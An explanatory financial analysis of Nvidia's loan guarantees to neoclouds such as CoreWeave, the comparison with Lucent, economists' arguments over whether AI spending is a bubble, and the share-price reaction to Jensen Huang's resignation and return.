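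The $6.3 billion comes to about $960 million a year if spread evenly over its term. That is 7% of CoreWeave's expected revenue for 2026, and would cover little more than 25% of its annual interest bill at the latest quarter's rate. That amount could help CoreWeave withstand the loss of a modest customer, but not a collapse in demand.

In July 2026 Nvidia began offering to rent back unused chips from other neoclouds at a fixed rate, according to *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026). A bank considering a loan can then assume at least that much income even if the neocloud's customers leave. Nvidia later joined a $500 billion financing platform with six institutional partners, and may guarantee up to $125 billion of it. That is more than the $105 billion maximum for OpenAI's Ohio site, but it is not yet an obligation.

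By late October Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements directly with neoclouds, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). It had also been giving its customers longer to pay. The average wait for payment had grown from 45 to 60 days, according to an August post by the same venture capitalist (Tunguz, 2026). At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional credit, though not all of it went to neoclouds.

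### How a loss of support would spread

Joe Kaiser of Switchyard Partners, who invests in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders such as Blackstone back CoreWeave's projects because Nvidia has given a written guarantee, which lowers the interest rate. He said neoclouds would be in trouble if lenders decided that the guarantee was "not worth what it was worth a week ago".

A hypothetical example shows why a higher interest rate could do so much damage. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan, which it repays in equal instalments over five years. It earns $2.6 billion a year in rent after running costs, and the chips are worthless by the end of the loan.

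| | Loan at 9% | Loan at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan payment | $2.06 billion | $2.22 billion |
| Left for the owners each year | $0.54 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Left for the owners over five years | $2.7 billion | $1.9 billion |

At 9% the owners make a profit on their $2 billion, but at 12% they lose money, so they shouldn't buy the chips.

Lenders could also ask the neocloud to put in more of its own money. If it had to supply 40% of the price instead of 20%, its $2 billion would buy only $5 billion of chips. Nvidia would lose half the order even though the neocloud's customers wanted as much computing power as before. Slower growth would probably lower the neocloud's share price, and it would then raise less money by selling new shares.

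Kaiser's argument is weaker for guarantees that Nvidia had already signed, because it could still afford to honour them with operating income of $77.5 billion in the latest quarter. Future guarantees were more doubtful. CoreWeave spends so much more than it earns that it constantly needs new loans, and a less generous Nvidia chief executive could hurt it without breaking any contract, by declining to guarantee those loans.

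### CoreWeave and IREN while Huang was out

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October, while Huang was still in charge of Nvidia. *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (trend.at, 2026) linked the fall to growing fears of an AI bubble. The shares jumped by about a quarter on 11 November, after the company reported its results, and Huang resigned the next day.

| Session | CoreWeave | IREN | Nvidia | News |
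|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | about +25% | – | +2.9% | First session after CoreWeave's results |
| 12 November | about −9% | – | −4.3% | Huang's resignation |
| 17 November, after hours | +9% | +10% | nearly +5% | Nvidia's results |
| 20 November | −12.0% | – | −14.0% | Wide fall in AI shares |
| 23 November | +22.3% | +23.5% | +31.5% | Huang's return |

The 9% loss on 12 November comes from Gioino and may not be the closing figure. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026) reported a 6.4% loss early in the session. CoreWeave opened at $50.76 and had recovered to $57.44 by 11:20 a.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure Names Rally Together* (2026). Even a 9% loss would have left the shares about 14% higher than before the results, so investors evidently disliked Huang's resignation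 but gave it less weight than one good quarter.

Investors had worried that Colette Kress would cut Nvidia's financing, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). On the evening of 17 November, the board ruled out Huang's return and Kress said that the financing would continue, though selectively. CoreWeave, IREN and Nebius then rose by about twice as much as Nvidia. Nvidia's higher sales forecast must have helped, since AMD also gained 4%. Still, investors seem to have cared more about whether the support would continue than about who at Nvidia provided it. CoreWeave also played down Huang's departure and called Nvidia a key partner, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力租赁商CoreWeave淡化黄仁勋离任影响 称英伟达仍是关键合作伙伴* (2026), but it had to reassure its lenders in any case.

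CoreWeave and IREN rose much more on 23 November than AMD, which gained 6.85%. This looks like better evidence that the neoclouds depended on Huang, but it could also be because they have far more debt than AMD. *Leverage*, the use of borrowed money to pay for investment, makes share prices swing more. If a company has assets worth $100 and debts of $70, its shares are worth $30. A 5% rise in the value of the assets adds $5, which is a 17% gain for shareholders. The neoclouds could therefore have outpaced AMD simply because investors felt better about AI.

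### Does Nvidia subsidise most of its buyers?

Baker (2026) wrote in *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* that "the bulk of Nvidia's chips" apparently went to companies that Nvidia was subsidising through shareholdings, loans or loan guarantees. He based the claim on an article in *The Wall Street Journal*.

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into sales to hyperscalers and sales to everyone else. The latest figures are from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, and the previous quarter's are from S&P Global (2026).

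| Buyers | Quarter to July | Quarter to October | Share of October data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $48.7 billion | $60.1 billion | 56% |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | $40.3 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

Hyperscalers can pay for their chips without Nvidia's help. Many also plan to borrow heavily for data centres, but a lender to Microsoft or Alphabet has little need for a guarantee from Nvidia. Nvidia's other data-centre customers account for 41% of its total revenue, so that is the largest share that could come from customers it has subsidised. The true share must be lower, because the group also includes governments and ordinary businesses, as Kress told analysts in August, according to Fortune (2026). Tunguz sometimes calls the whole group "neoclouds", which makes the neoclouds look bigger than they are.

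Baker could reply that some of the hyperscalers' orders are indirectly subsidised. For example, Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI, which pays partly with money from investors such as Nvidia. This is a fair point, but his claim would require a lot of such orders. For subsidised buyers to make up half of Nvidia's revenue, every customer in the second group would have to be subsidised, along with 17% of the hyperscalers' purchases. If only half of the second group's purchases were subsidised, 57% of the hyperscalers' purchases would have to be.

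"Subsidised" is also too strong a word for some of the support. If Nvidia buys a neocloud's shares at the price other investors pay, the neocloud gets money it might have raised elsewhere. A guarantee is more like a subsidy, because the neocloud could not borrow so cheaply without it.

Baker himself noticed that the hyperscalers seemed to be carrying on as before. He suggested that they might now be less likely to borrow trillions for data centres. A simpler explanation for their behaviour is that they had never needed Nvidia's money.

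His argument is stronger when applied to Nvidia's growth. Over the past year, sales to hyperscalers rose 71% and sales to the second group rose 195%. The second group supplied about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase in quarterly data-centre revenue, or 56%. If Nvidia's support made a large part of those purchases possible, its growth would have been much slower without that support. Nvidia doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate how large that part was.

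More recently, hyperscalers have contributed more of the growth than other customers. They accounted for about $11 billion of the latest quarter's increase in data-centre revenue, against $7 billion from everyone else. Other customers' share of that revenue fell from 45.3% to 44.1%, which Tunguz connects with tighter financing. Kress's remarks can't have caused the fall, because the quarter ended on 25 October, more than three weeks before she announced her firmer line. Huang's reported pullback might have caused it, but a change of about one percentage point could also come from the timing of a few large deliveries.

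### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers often help customers pay for their products. Carmakers have lent money to drivers for about a century, and makers of aircraft and farm machinery offer similar financing. A supplier may understand the equipment better than a bank does, and knows how to resell it if the customer stops paying.

Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, distinguishes this practice from *round-tripping*, which happened occasionally during the dot-com boom. In his example, two start-ups secretly agree to buy advertising from each other. Both report higher revenue, although the same money has only gone back and forth and neither has earned anything. Investors who look only at revenue may give them money they don't deserve. Smith notes that something similar can happen legally and by accident.

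CoreWeave's purchases look much more like ordinary supplier finance. The company receives working chips and rents them to customers who use them, and most of the money it pays Nvidia comes from other lenders and investors. Nvidia reports its shareholdings and guarantees, so investors can take them into account, at least roughly.

Kress has defended the deals by pointing to the neoclouds' unmet demand. She has also called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", according to Fortune, meaning that someone else can use the equipment if a partner changes its plans. This argument is persuasive if one neocloud fails while the others have no spare capacity, but it would be much weaker if the whole industry had too many chips. That is close to the second danger Smith describes, that such deals tie the fortunes of all the AI companies together.

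Tunguz argues that Nvidia also supports neoclouds to become less dependent on customers who would like to stop buying from it. The hyperscalers (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) are developing chips to replace Nvidia's, while neoclouds are not. He therefore thinks Kress's tighter terms could strengthen the hyperscalers.

All of this depends on somebody eventually paying for AI services out of their own income. CoreWeave's full data centres are good evidence that AI companies want its computing power, but weaker evidence that they can keep paying for it. OpenAI, which had agreed by September 2025 to spend up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, still relies on investors' money. CoreWeave's backlog equals about ten years of its current annual revenue, so much of its value depends on whether customers can still pay years from now. The reported shortfall in OpenAI's revenue was therefore also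 bad news for the companies that rent computing power to it.

### The comparison with Lucent

Critics of supplier finance often point to Lucent, an American maker of telephone and internet equipment that AT&T spun off in 1996. New telecom companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, so Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment. By 2000 it had committed about $8 billion to customer financing. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, a wireless company called Winstar. When investors stopped funding the new telecom companies, many went bankrupt, including Winstar in April 2001. Lucent lost loan repayments and customers at the same time, and by 2002 its shares traded below $1.

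Lucent's $8 billion of commitments equaled about a quarter of its annual revenue in 2000. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees, most of which have not yet taken effect, also equal about a quarter of its annualized revenue, based on its latest quarter. Like Lucent's borrowers, neoclouds build expensive networks of equipment before they make a profit and need new funding every year.

Nvidia's profits make the comparison with Lucent a poor one. Lucent's commitments were several times its net income in 2000, while Nvidia earns $118 billion in operating income in less than five months. Nvidia could take heavy losses on its partners and still be very profitable, as long as its other customers kept buying.

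Demand is also different, at least for now. Telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and most of it sat unused after the crash, whereas CoreWeave says it has almost nothing left to rent. But fibre can sit unused for years and still be useful, while an AI chip loses much of its value as soon as better ones arrive. If demand fell for two or three years, a neocloud's chips might never earn back their cost.

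The SEC also later charged Lucent with improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year. Nobody has shown anything similar at Nvidia, but investors can't yet rule it out because of the company's accounting inquiry and late filing.

Lost sales contributed more to Lucent's collapse than bad loans did. Its annual revenue fell by more than $20 billion between 2000 and 2002, well over twice what it had committed to lend, partly because big, established telephone companies that had bought equipment without its loans also cut their orders. Nvidia faces an equivalent risk if hyperscalers decide they have enough chips. If they cut their purchases by 25%, Nvidia would lose $15 billion of revenue each quarter, and in little more than six months the lost sales would exceed the $32 billion total of its agreements with neoclouds.

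## Jared Bernstein's case that AI is probably a bubble

Nvidia's sales depend mostly on hyperscalers continuing to buy its chips. Jared Bernstein, an economist who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers from 2023 to 2025, doubts that these companies can earn enough from AI to justify their spending. He and Ryan Cummings, a former colleague at the council, have argued since October 2025 that AI is more likely than not a bubble.

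He made the case again on 12 November 2026, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, in a recorded conversation with two other economists, Paul Krugman and Jason Furman. Krugman, a Nobel laureate, published the transcript as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026). Furman, of Harvard, chaired the same council under President Obama. Bernstein said that "when I'm being disciplined, I describe it as probably a bubble". He also said he expects AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even to transform it.

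Those two opinions are compatible. In *Warning* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2025), a *New York Times* opinion article, he and Cummings pointed out that dot-com investors were right about the internet's importance but wrong about which companies would succeed and when.

### The argument

Bernstein's case consists of three claims:

1. Companies are spending an enormous amount on AI.
2. The revenue they can plausibly expect from it is too small or will come too late.
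3. They are borrowing more of the money, which could make a bust worse.

Few dispute that the spending is enormous. Bernstein and Cummings estimated in 2025 that AI investment's share of the economy was already nearly a third larger than internet investment's share during the dot-com boom. Heavy investment could mean that well-informed companies expect high profits, but Bernstein pointed out that it is not evidence against a bubble. Asked in an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2025) whether huge sums were still going into AI, he replied that huge sums had gone into every past bubble, starting with Dutch tulips in the 1600s.

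The 2025 article also relied on share prices, but that evidence is now weaker in Nvidia's case. Nvidia's shares cost about 55 times its earnings then, and about 13 times its annualized latest-quarter earnings on 4 December 2026. The two ratios may use slightly different measures of earnings, but most of the change comes from Nvidia's much higher profits. The lower ratio is reassuring only if those profits last, and they depend on the customer spending that Bernstein thinks is excessive.

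Nir Kaissar, a Bloomberg columnist, objected early on that the largest technology companies are far more profitable than the leading companies of the dot-com boom were. Bernstein answered in a companion post that, apart from Nvidia, these companies were getting almost all their profit growth from businesses other than AI, such as advertising and online shopping. Past profits from those businesses do not show that an AI data centre will pay for itself.

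One of Bernstein's examples was wrong, however. He wrote that AI had contributed only 13 percentage points of a 157% rise in revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure's revenue had actually grown by 31%, and the 157% was the growth of its AI services alone. AI therefore supplied about two-fifths of Azure's growth, rather than the roughly one-twelfth his figures implied. The distinction between AI profits and other profits is still sensible, but AI was already more important to Microsoft's growth than he suggested.

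### How they estimate the gap

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, published on 25 September, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimate that six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in revenue from it. The six are Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

A new data centre normally takes years to pay for itself, so a gap at this stage is not alarming in itself. It is more useful to look at how much revenue the companies need in future. Bernstein and Cummings estimate this with a *discounted cash flow* model, which treats money received later as worth less than money received now. They take the spending as given and work backwards to the revenue that would justify it. To find the break-even point, they use the average return that each company's lenders and shareholders require as the discount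 rate.

As a simplified example, suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last six years, its investors require a 10% annual return, and half of its revenue goes on electricity, staff and tax. The table gives the revenue it needs to break even, and what happens if one assumption changes. All the figures are invented.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year | Total revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
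| As above | $46 billion for six years | $276 billion |
| Investors require 15% | $53 billion for six years | $317 billion |
| Revenue starts a year late | $58 billion for five years | $290 billion |
| Chips last four years | $63 billion for four years | $252 billion |

The company needs far more than $100 billion because it has running costs and has to pay its investors for waiting. Delays also lose it money, because the chips wear out or become obsolete even when nobody is renting them. Technology companies generally expect AI chips to earn revenue for five or six years.

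Bernstein and Cummings calculate, using their own assumptions, that the six companies need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue over the next six years to break even on what they have already spent, and $3.8 trillion to earn the same return as on their existing businesses. In the next year, the companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion, which is three to four and a half times this year's estimated revenue. This implies revenue of roughly $180 billion this year.

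Bernstein and Cummings also describe the requirement as a 13- to 45-fold increase, which makes it sound more extreme than it is. Spread evenly, $2.4 trillion over six years is $400 billion a year, a little over twice the current rate. They seem to have reached 13 by dividing six years of revenue by one year's.

The required revenue is much higher when they include planned spending. They expect the six companies to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, and calculate that this would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. The lower figure is about as much as the six companies earned from all their businesses in the past decade.

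Starting from $180 billion, AI revenue would have to grow by about 35% a year to total $13.1 trillion over ten years, or by 41% a year to total $18.7 trillion. It is growing faster than that now. If the companies made about $180 billion of their $277 billion this year, they made more than in the previous two years combined, so revenue must have risen by at least two-thirds. But few businesses of that size have kept up such growth for a decade. Steady growth would also bring in only about $245 billion next year, less than half of what the model requires, and later revenue would have to be even higher to make up for the delay.

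Much therefore depends on how quickly businesses learn to use AI well enough that they will pay more for it. Bernstein and Cummings compare AI with electricity, which supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before they got the full benefit. The comparison may exaggerate the likely delay, because a company can start using an AI model in minutes, although reorganising its work around the model will take longer.

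### Revenue, losses and spending so far

Other analysts have reached similar figures for the revenue required. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) discusses a comparison by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, in which the estimates ranged from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030. That is about five or six times the most generous count of what companies now make from AI. The estimates probably share many of the same spending forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The agreement also doesn't show whether companies will earn that much.

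The generous count implies current revenue of about $500 billion a year, nearly three times the $180 billion implied by the September estimate. It is hard to say which is closer to the truth because, for example, if AI helps Meta choose better advertisements, the extra revenue looks like ordinary advertising revenue. To reach the 2030 range, revenue would have to grow by 50% to 57% a year from $500 billion, or roughly double every year from $180 billion.

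OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to assess because AI is their whole business. Bernstein and Cummings used leaked accounts to calculate that in 2025 OpenAI lost about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic about $1.76. Relative to revenue, these losses were more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI's total loss in 2025 was about 75% of what Uber lost over eight years.

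Both companies have grown quickly since, so the 2025 ratios are probably too pessimistic for 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, which is short of its internal target but nearly four times the $13 billion it expected to earn in 2025. Growth like this is the best evidence against Bernstein's case, because it is much faster than the industry as a whole would need.

The AI laboratories' losses also make the hyperscalers' revenue less reliable. Ross Sandler of Barclays estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide 73% of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, according to *The AI Demand Bubble* in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter highly critical of the industry. A company that loses $1.60 for each dollar it earns spends $2.60, so its customers cover only 38% of its costs. If the 2025 loss ratios still held, investors would indirectly be paying for nearly half of Amazon's AI revenue.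 Investors' share is probably lower now, but Amazon's sales would still fall if investors suddenly lost confidence in the two laboratories.

The combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will rise from about $940 billion in 2026 to over $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to projections in IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications*. The 2026 figure is about five times the AI revenue that Bernstein and Cummings imply for this year, although some of the spending is on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

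The useful life of the chips is also uncertain. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, points out that companies overstate their current profits if they spread the cost of servers over more years than the servers remain valuable. Analysts disagree about the size of this effect. A shorter lifetime would strengthen Bernstein's case, but buildings and power connections can outlast several generations of chips, which helps the companies.

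Spending this much may still be reasonable for a hyperscaler. *Moat or Mirage*, a paper from the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that falling behind in AI could cost a hyperscaler more than building too much. Google, for instance, might accept a poor return on data centres to protect its search business. This explains well why the companies keep spending, but it doesn't help shareholders who have valued the data centres as a source of new profit. Cummings told Axios that he expects trillions of dollars in AI profits eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline".

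### The growth in borrowing

Bernstein told Krugman that he had become more worried about leverage since October 2025. Companies such as Meta and Amazon had at first paid for most of their AI spending with cash from their existing businesses but were now borrowing much more.

The figures support Bernstein. Dubach cites a projection that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, will fall by about 90% in 2026, and reports that Meta's long-term debt more than doubled to $58.7 billion. The five large companies in IEEE ComSoc's projections will issue at least $220 billion to $250 billion of debt in 2026 and around $400 billion in 2027. If all of it went into capital expenditure, borrowing would pay for about a quarter of their capital expenditure this year and nearly a third next year.

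Even so, hyperscalers are paying for most of the build-out themselves. Alphabet's profits remain large, and it could slow its spending if it needed cash. But hyperscalers' borrowing could hurt weaker companies such as CoreWeave. When companies sell a lot of new bonds, they may have to offer investors higher interest rates, which other borrowers then have to match. By August 2026, people were also worried about the market for US government debt, which the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discussed with Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo.

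### Furman's and Krugman's doubts

Furman was less willing than Bernstein to call AI a bubble, but he gave a good reason to doubt that AI companies will earn high profits. Google came to dominate internet search, but AI companies may struggle to do the same because people can switch easily between models, and can ask Claude how to move to ChatGPT. Most users may also be content with older, cheaper models, just as most drivers have no use for a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour. If he is right, AI could be enormously useful, but most of the benefit would go to customers.

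He distrusted this reasoning because of an earlier mistake. In April 2017 he had decided that Tesla was a bubble, because investors valued it more highly than Ford or General Motors even though it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%, and he said no future collapse could now make him right. Share prices have also risen since Bernstein and Cummings first gave their warning, though by much less. By late September 2026, the stock market had risen by 15% and AI companies' shares by more than 25%.

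The Tesla example is a fair warning about betting against one company, but it is less useful for judging an industry, since Tesla could succeed while many other electric-car makers failed. Bernstein's argument is about whether AI companies together can earn back what they are spending, and one company's great success might not be enough.

Furman's other doubt was about what he called "small probabilities of infinity". He said Anthropic would not need a very high chance of "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation. For example, if a company had a 5% chance of being worth $20 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value would be $1 trillion. Investors who paid that price would lose everything 19 times out of 20, and onlookers would call it a bubble, but the price would have been reasonable.

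This argument works better for one company than for the whole industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI cannot both take over everything. A small chance of such a success also cannot justify a risky loan at an ordinary rate, because shareholders would profit hugely but the lender would only get the loan back with interest.

Furman said a bubble would not surprise him, but he was "too humble" to believe his own analysis or act on it. He owns a fund that tries to hold shares in every listed company in the world, which he saw as an implicit bet against a bubble. Bernstein said he had sold part of his holdings in the sector and no longer owned shares in SpaceX.

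Krugman was also unsure. He found the valuations hard to understand, because the companies that spent the most during the dot-com boom did not capture much of the gain. But he saw no sign of the popular obsession of earlier bubbles. In the late 1990s bars showed the business channel CNBC instead of sport, and during the housing bubble television ran programmes such as *Flip This House*. Established companies are doing most of the AI spending, and Krugman half-seriously suggested that their billionaire founders were having a midlife crisis and trying to repeat their early success.

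Bernstein had partly answered this point a year earlier, when he wrote that amateur investors probably traded too little to create a large and lasting AI bubble. He suggested that professionals might be copying one another. In a 1992 model by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, sensible people ignore their own information because they think others know more. Index funds add to the effect because they have to hold more of whatever has risen in value. The lack of a popular mania is therefore only weak evidence against a bubble, although it may mean that fewer households have made large, deliberate bets on AI.

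Bernstein's favorite explanation is closer to Furman's view than to his own. He cited 2009 work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, who showed that it can be rational to invest heavily in a new technology before anyone knows how profitable it will be, because those who wait may miss the gains. If the technology then disappoints, prices fall as they would after a bubble, even though investors did not overpay given what they knew. A crash in AI shares would therefore not by itself prove Bernstein right.

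### What Bernstein has said about Nvidia

Bernstein does not appear to have commented publicly on Huang's exit or return. Krugman opened their conversation by saying he hoped they could "stay off of honeypots for the most part", a reference to the espionage allegation, and Bernstein replied with his general argument about AI spending. He and Cummings had made most of that argument before Huang resigned, so it is not an explanation of the November price moves or a response to them.

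He has said more about circular financing, mainly as a problem for the whole industry. In September he and Cummings noted that some of the AI revenue they counted came from companies in which the seller owned a stake. Without that revenue, the companies would need to earn even more in future. In October they named Nvidia as one of the AI companies that had helped to fund OpenAI and Anthropic. They thought this funding showed "the fragility of the entire arrangement". If OpenAI and Anthropic lost customers to cheaper open-source models, the hyperscalers would sell less computing power and their stakes in the two laboratories would lose value at the same time.

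Bernstein added on 12 November that circular financing and opaque borrowing could make a bust worse, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). Nvidia's guarantees are one example of this danger, but Bernstein did not predict that Huang's departure would cause the bust.

### What a bust could do to the economy

The three economists agreed that a bust would affect the United States mainly through the *wealth effect*, people's tendency to spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall. Bernstein used an estimate that each dollar of stock market wealth adds 2.8 cents to consumer spending. In October 2025 the seven largest technology companies were worth $20.4 trillion. If they lost a third of that, consumers would spend about $190 billion less, over half a percent of GDP.

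By the same arithmetic, Nvidia's loss of about $2.4 trillion between its record close and 4 December would reduce spending by about $68 billion if it lasted. The effect on the United States would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares, and people may not change their spending after a fall of only two months.

The economy has also become more dependent on the boom. In 2025 Bernstein and Cummings cited the economist Mark Zandi's estimate that the wealth effect from AI was adding 0.4 percentage points to economic growth, compared with 0.6 points at the peak of the dot-com bubble. In the November conversation, Furman put the boom's contribution at 0.6 to 0.7 points, and Bernstein said Zandi now estimated 0.7. The economy would lose that boost if share prices merely stopped rising, and if they fell sharply, the wealth effect would reduce growth. The richest households, which account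 for most of the recent growth in consumer spending, would probably cut back most.

A fall in data-centre construction would hurt the American economy less than its size suggests. Furman estimated that about 75% of the investment is spent on imports, so a cut of $100 billion would directly reduce American production by only about $25 billion. Krugman observed that most of the rest of the cut would fall on Taiwan and South Korea.

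Furman also pointed out that falls in share prices rarely cause recessions on their own. Bernstein is more worried about what might accompany such a fall. In 2025 he and Cummings thought a bust could cause a recession but would probably do much less harm than the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and funds had not spread AI debt as widely through the financial system, and lenders seemed to recognise the risk, since they were charging CoreWeave about 9% interest when the US government paid around 4%. His comments on opaque borrowing suggest that he has become less confident of this. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, also treats fragile financing as a separate danger, and thinks its effects are much harder to estimate than those of lost spending.

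Furman's greatest fear was about jobs. Companies often lay off workers in a recession and rehire them afterwards, but he said that this time they might use AI instead and never rehire. Raw Story quoted him as saying, "That terrifies me."

They were also unsure whether the government would help. Krugman thought if a bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would not agree on any extra spending or tax cuts. Furman would not predict what President Trump would do, because Trump had acted aggressively during the COVID-19 pandemic and might like to sign stimulus cheques again. Bernstein noted that the budget deficit was already above 6% of GDP, which would make a large rescue harder to finance.

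## Whether the share-price swings are evidence of a bubble

Bernstein's case that AI is probably a bubble uses figures on spending and revenue, and does not depend on Huang. Dean Baker, by contrast, wrote in the subtitle of his 16 November article that anyone who believes Huang is "essential to the AI boom" must also believe that the boom is a bubble.

This is a conditional claim, and Baker did not say that Huang was essential. To use it as an argument from Nvidia's share price, one needs three premises:

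1. The AI boom needs Huang, as investors showed when they sold AI shares after he left and bought them when he came back.
2. If the demand for AI were real, it would survive the loss of one executive.
3. A boom that depends on something other than real demand is a bubble.

### Testing the premises

Most objections are to the second premise, because a founder can add value. Shay Boloor of Futurum Equities was worried about Nvidia's next decade without Huang, but did not expect its revenue to disappear in the next 12 to 18 months. Huang had repeatedly seen where computing was going before customers did, and he had close relationships with the largest customers and suppliers, and with the US government. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School thought the share price reflected Huang's leadership of the company, his ties to the administration and his ability to manage the dispute over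 chip exports.

These are good reasons for Nvidia to be worth less without Huang, but Baker's claim is about the whole AI boom. If Nvidia made worse decisions under someone else, customers could buy more chips from AMD or Google. The objection works against Baker only if the whole industry depends on Nvidia's progress. For example, some planned data centres may be profitable only if each new generation of chips makes computing much cheaper. If a successor slowed that progress, companies would build fewer data centres, even though nobody had been fooled about demand.

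Trading on 12 November counts against the first premise. Tuoi Tre News' *Investors worry the AI trade needs Nvidia's Huang and its largesse* (2026), a Reuters article, reported that shares in three Chinese makers of AI chips rose by nearly 10% that day. AMD and Broadcom shares rose too. If investors had thought that demand for AI chips depended on Huang, they should have sold these shares as well. They seem to have expected customers to buy the same amount of computing power from other companies.

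However, shares in companies that relied on Nvidia's money fell. These included CoreWeave and Naver, a South Korean internet company in which Nvidia took a $1 billion stake by financing a data-centre expansion. So investors thought Huang mattered to the part of the boom that Nvidia was financing, which is the part Baker was writing about. Baker's argument therefore depends on his claim that Nvidia subsidised most of its buyers, which Nvidia's sales figures don't support.

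The third premise fails because a boom can be fragile without being overpriced. If Nvidia's guarantee lets a neocloud build a data centre that later earns back its cost, the demand was real and the neocloud lacked only credit. The same distinction applies to Nvidia's dependence on one person. In *The trillion-dollar man and Nvidia's succession void*, published in *The Straits Times*, Khanna (2026) argued that the size of the November rally should worry investors because it showed that Nvidia was "a one-man bet". That is a good reason to want a successor in place, but shares that carry this risk can still be fairly priced.

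One of Baker's own points suggests that some of the demand is real. He thinks Nvidia's suspected sales to China matter a lot to its profits, because those buyers presumably paid full price. A buyer who pays full price and gets around export controls must want the chips very much. Nvidia could still lose that income if the government enforced the controls.

### How an event study works

To find out how much a piece of news changed a company's value, economists use an *event study*. They first look at earlier data to see how the share normally moves with the market. They then subtract that normal movement from what the share did when the news came out, which leaves the *abnormal return*:

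abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β (beta) is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and α (alpha) is the share's average drift, which is close to zero over a few days. For a share with a beta of 2, a 2% fall is normal when the market falls by 1%, and only a larger fall needs explaining. Economists then add up the abnormal returns over the period and check whether the total is larger than the share's usual ups and downs.

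The length of that period matters. A single day excludes most other news, but it can miss part of the reaction, because investors may have guessed some of the announcement beforehand or need time to understand it. A longer period captures more of the reaction, but also more of the effect of other news. If several pieces of news about the company come out together, the method can't separate their effects.

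Estimates of Huang's value therefore vary by a factor of ten:

| Basis of the estimate | Implied value of Huang |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's fall on 12 November | $180 billion |
| Its loss around his departure, as measured by The Irish Times | $570 billion |
| Its gain on 23 November | $956 billion |
| Its fall from 11 to 20 November | $1.17 trillion |
| Dan Ives's price targets, $300 with Huang and $225 without | $1.8 trillion |

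The second figure comes from The Irish Times' *Was Jensen Huang worth $570bn?* (2026) and is close to what Nvidia lost in the week to 13 November. The third is the basis for the headline of Hong (2026), *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. Ives's targets, from Croucher (2026), *Jensen Huang*, are one analyst's opinion and have not been tested in the market.

While Nvidia's shares were still falling, the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked a panel of finance professors whether the market-adjusted share-price reaction to Huang's departure gave a credible estimate of how investors had reassessed Nvidia's prospects under its expected next chief executive (Clark Center, *Nvidia*, 2026). Weighted by confidence, 59% agreed or strongly agreed and about a quarter disagreed (Clark Center, *In and Out at Nvidia*, 2026).

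John Campbell of Harvard agreed, but only because he took the question to include the new information that had led to the departure. Investors learned in the same fortnight that Huang might have been the target of a spy, that Nvidia might have misled them about its sales to China, and that Huang had left. The total share-price reaction reflects all three, so it is a much weaker measure of Huang's own value. Viral Acharya of New York University strongly agreed. He added that some of Huang's value might come from his effect on AI more widely, which would still be Huang's own contribution.

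### What happened when other chief executives left

Sudden deaths and illnesses give clearer evidence of how much a chief executive matters than resignations, because their timing usually has nothing to do with how the company is doing. *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026) treats them as natural experiments for this reason. A departure over a scandal is much harder to interpret, because the scandal is also bad news about the company.

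The most relevant study, by Moran Ofir of the University of Haifa and Yevgeny Mugerman of Bar-Ilan University, examined 2,501 departures from large and medium-sized American companies between 2005 and 2024, including 204 by "superstar" chief executives. The criteria for a superstar included a record of beating the market and either being a founder or having more than ten years in the job. The Israeli news site ynet reported the results in *אפקט אנבידיה* (2026).

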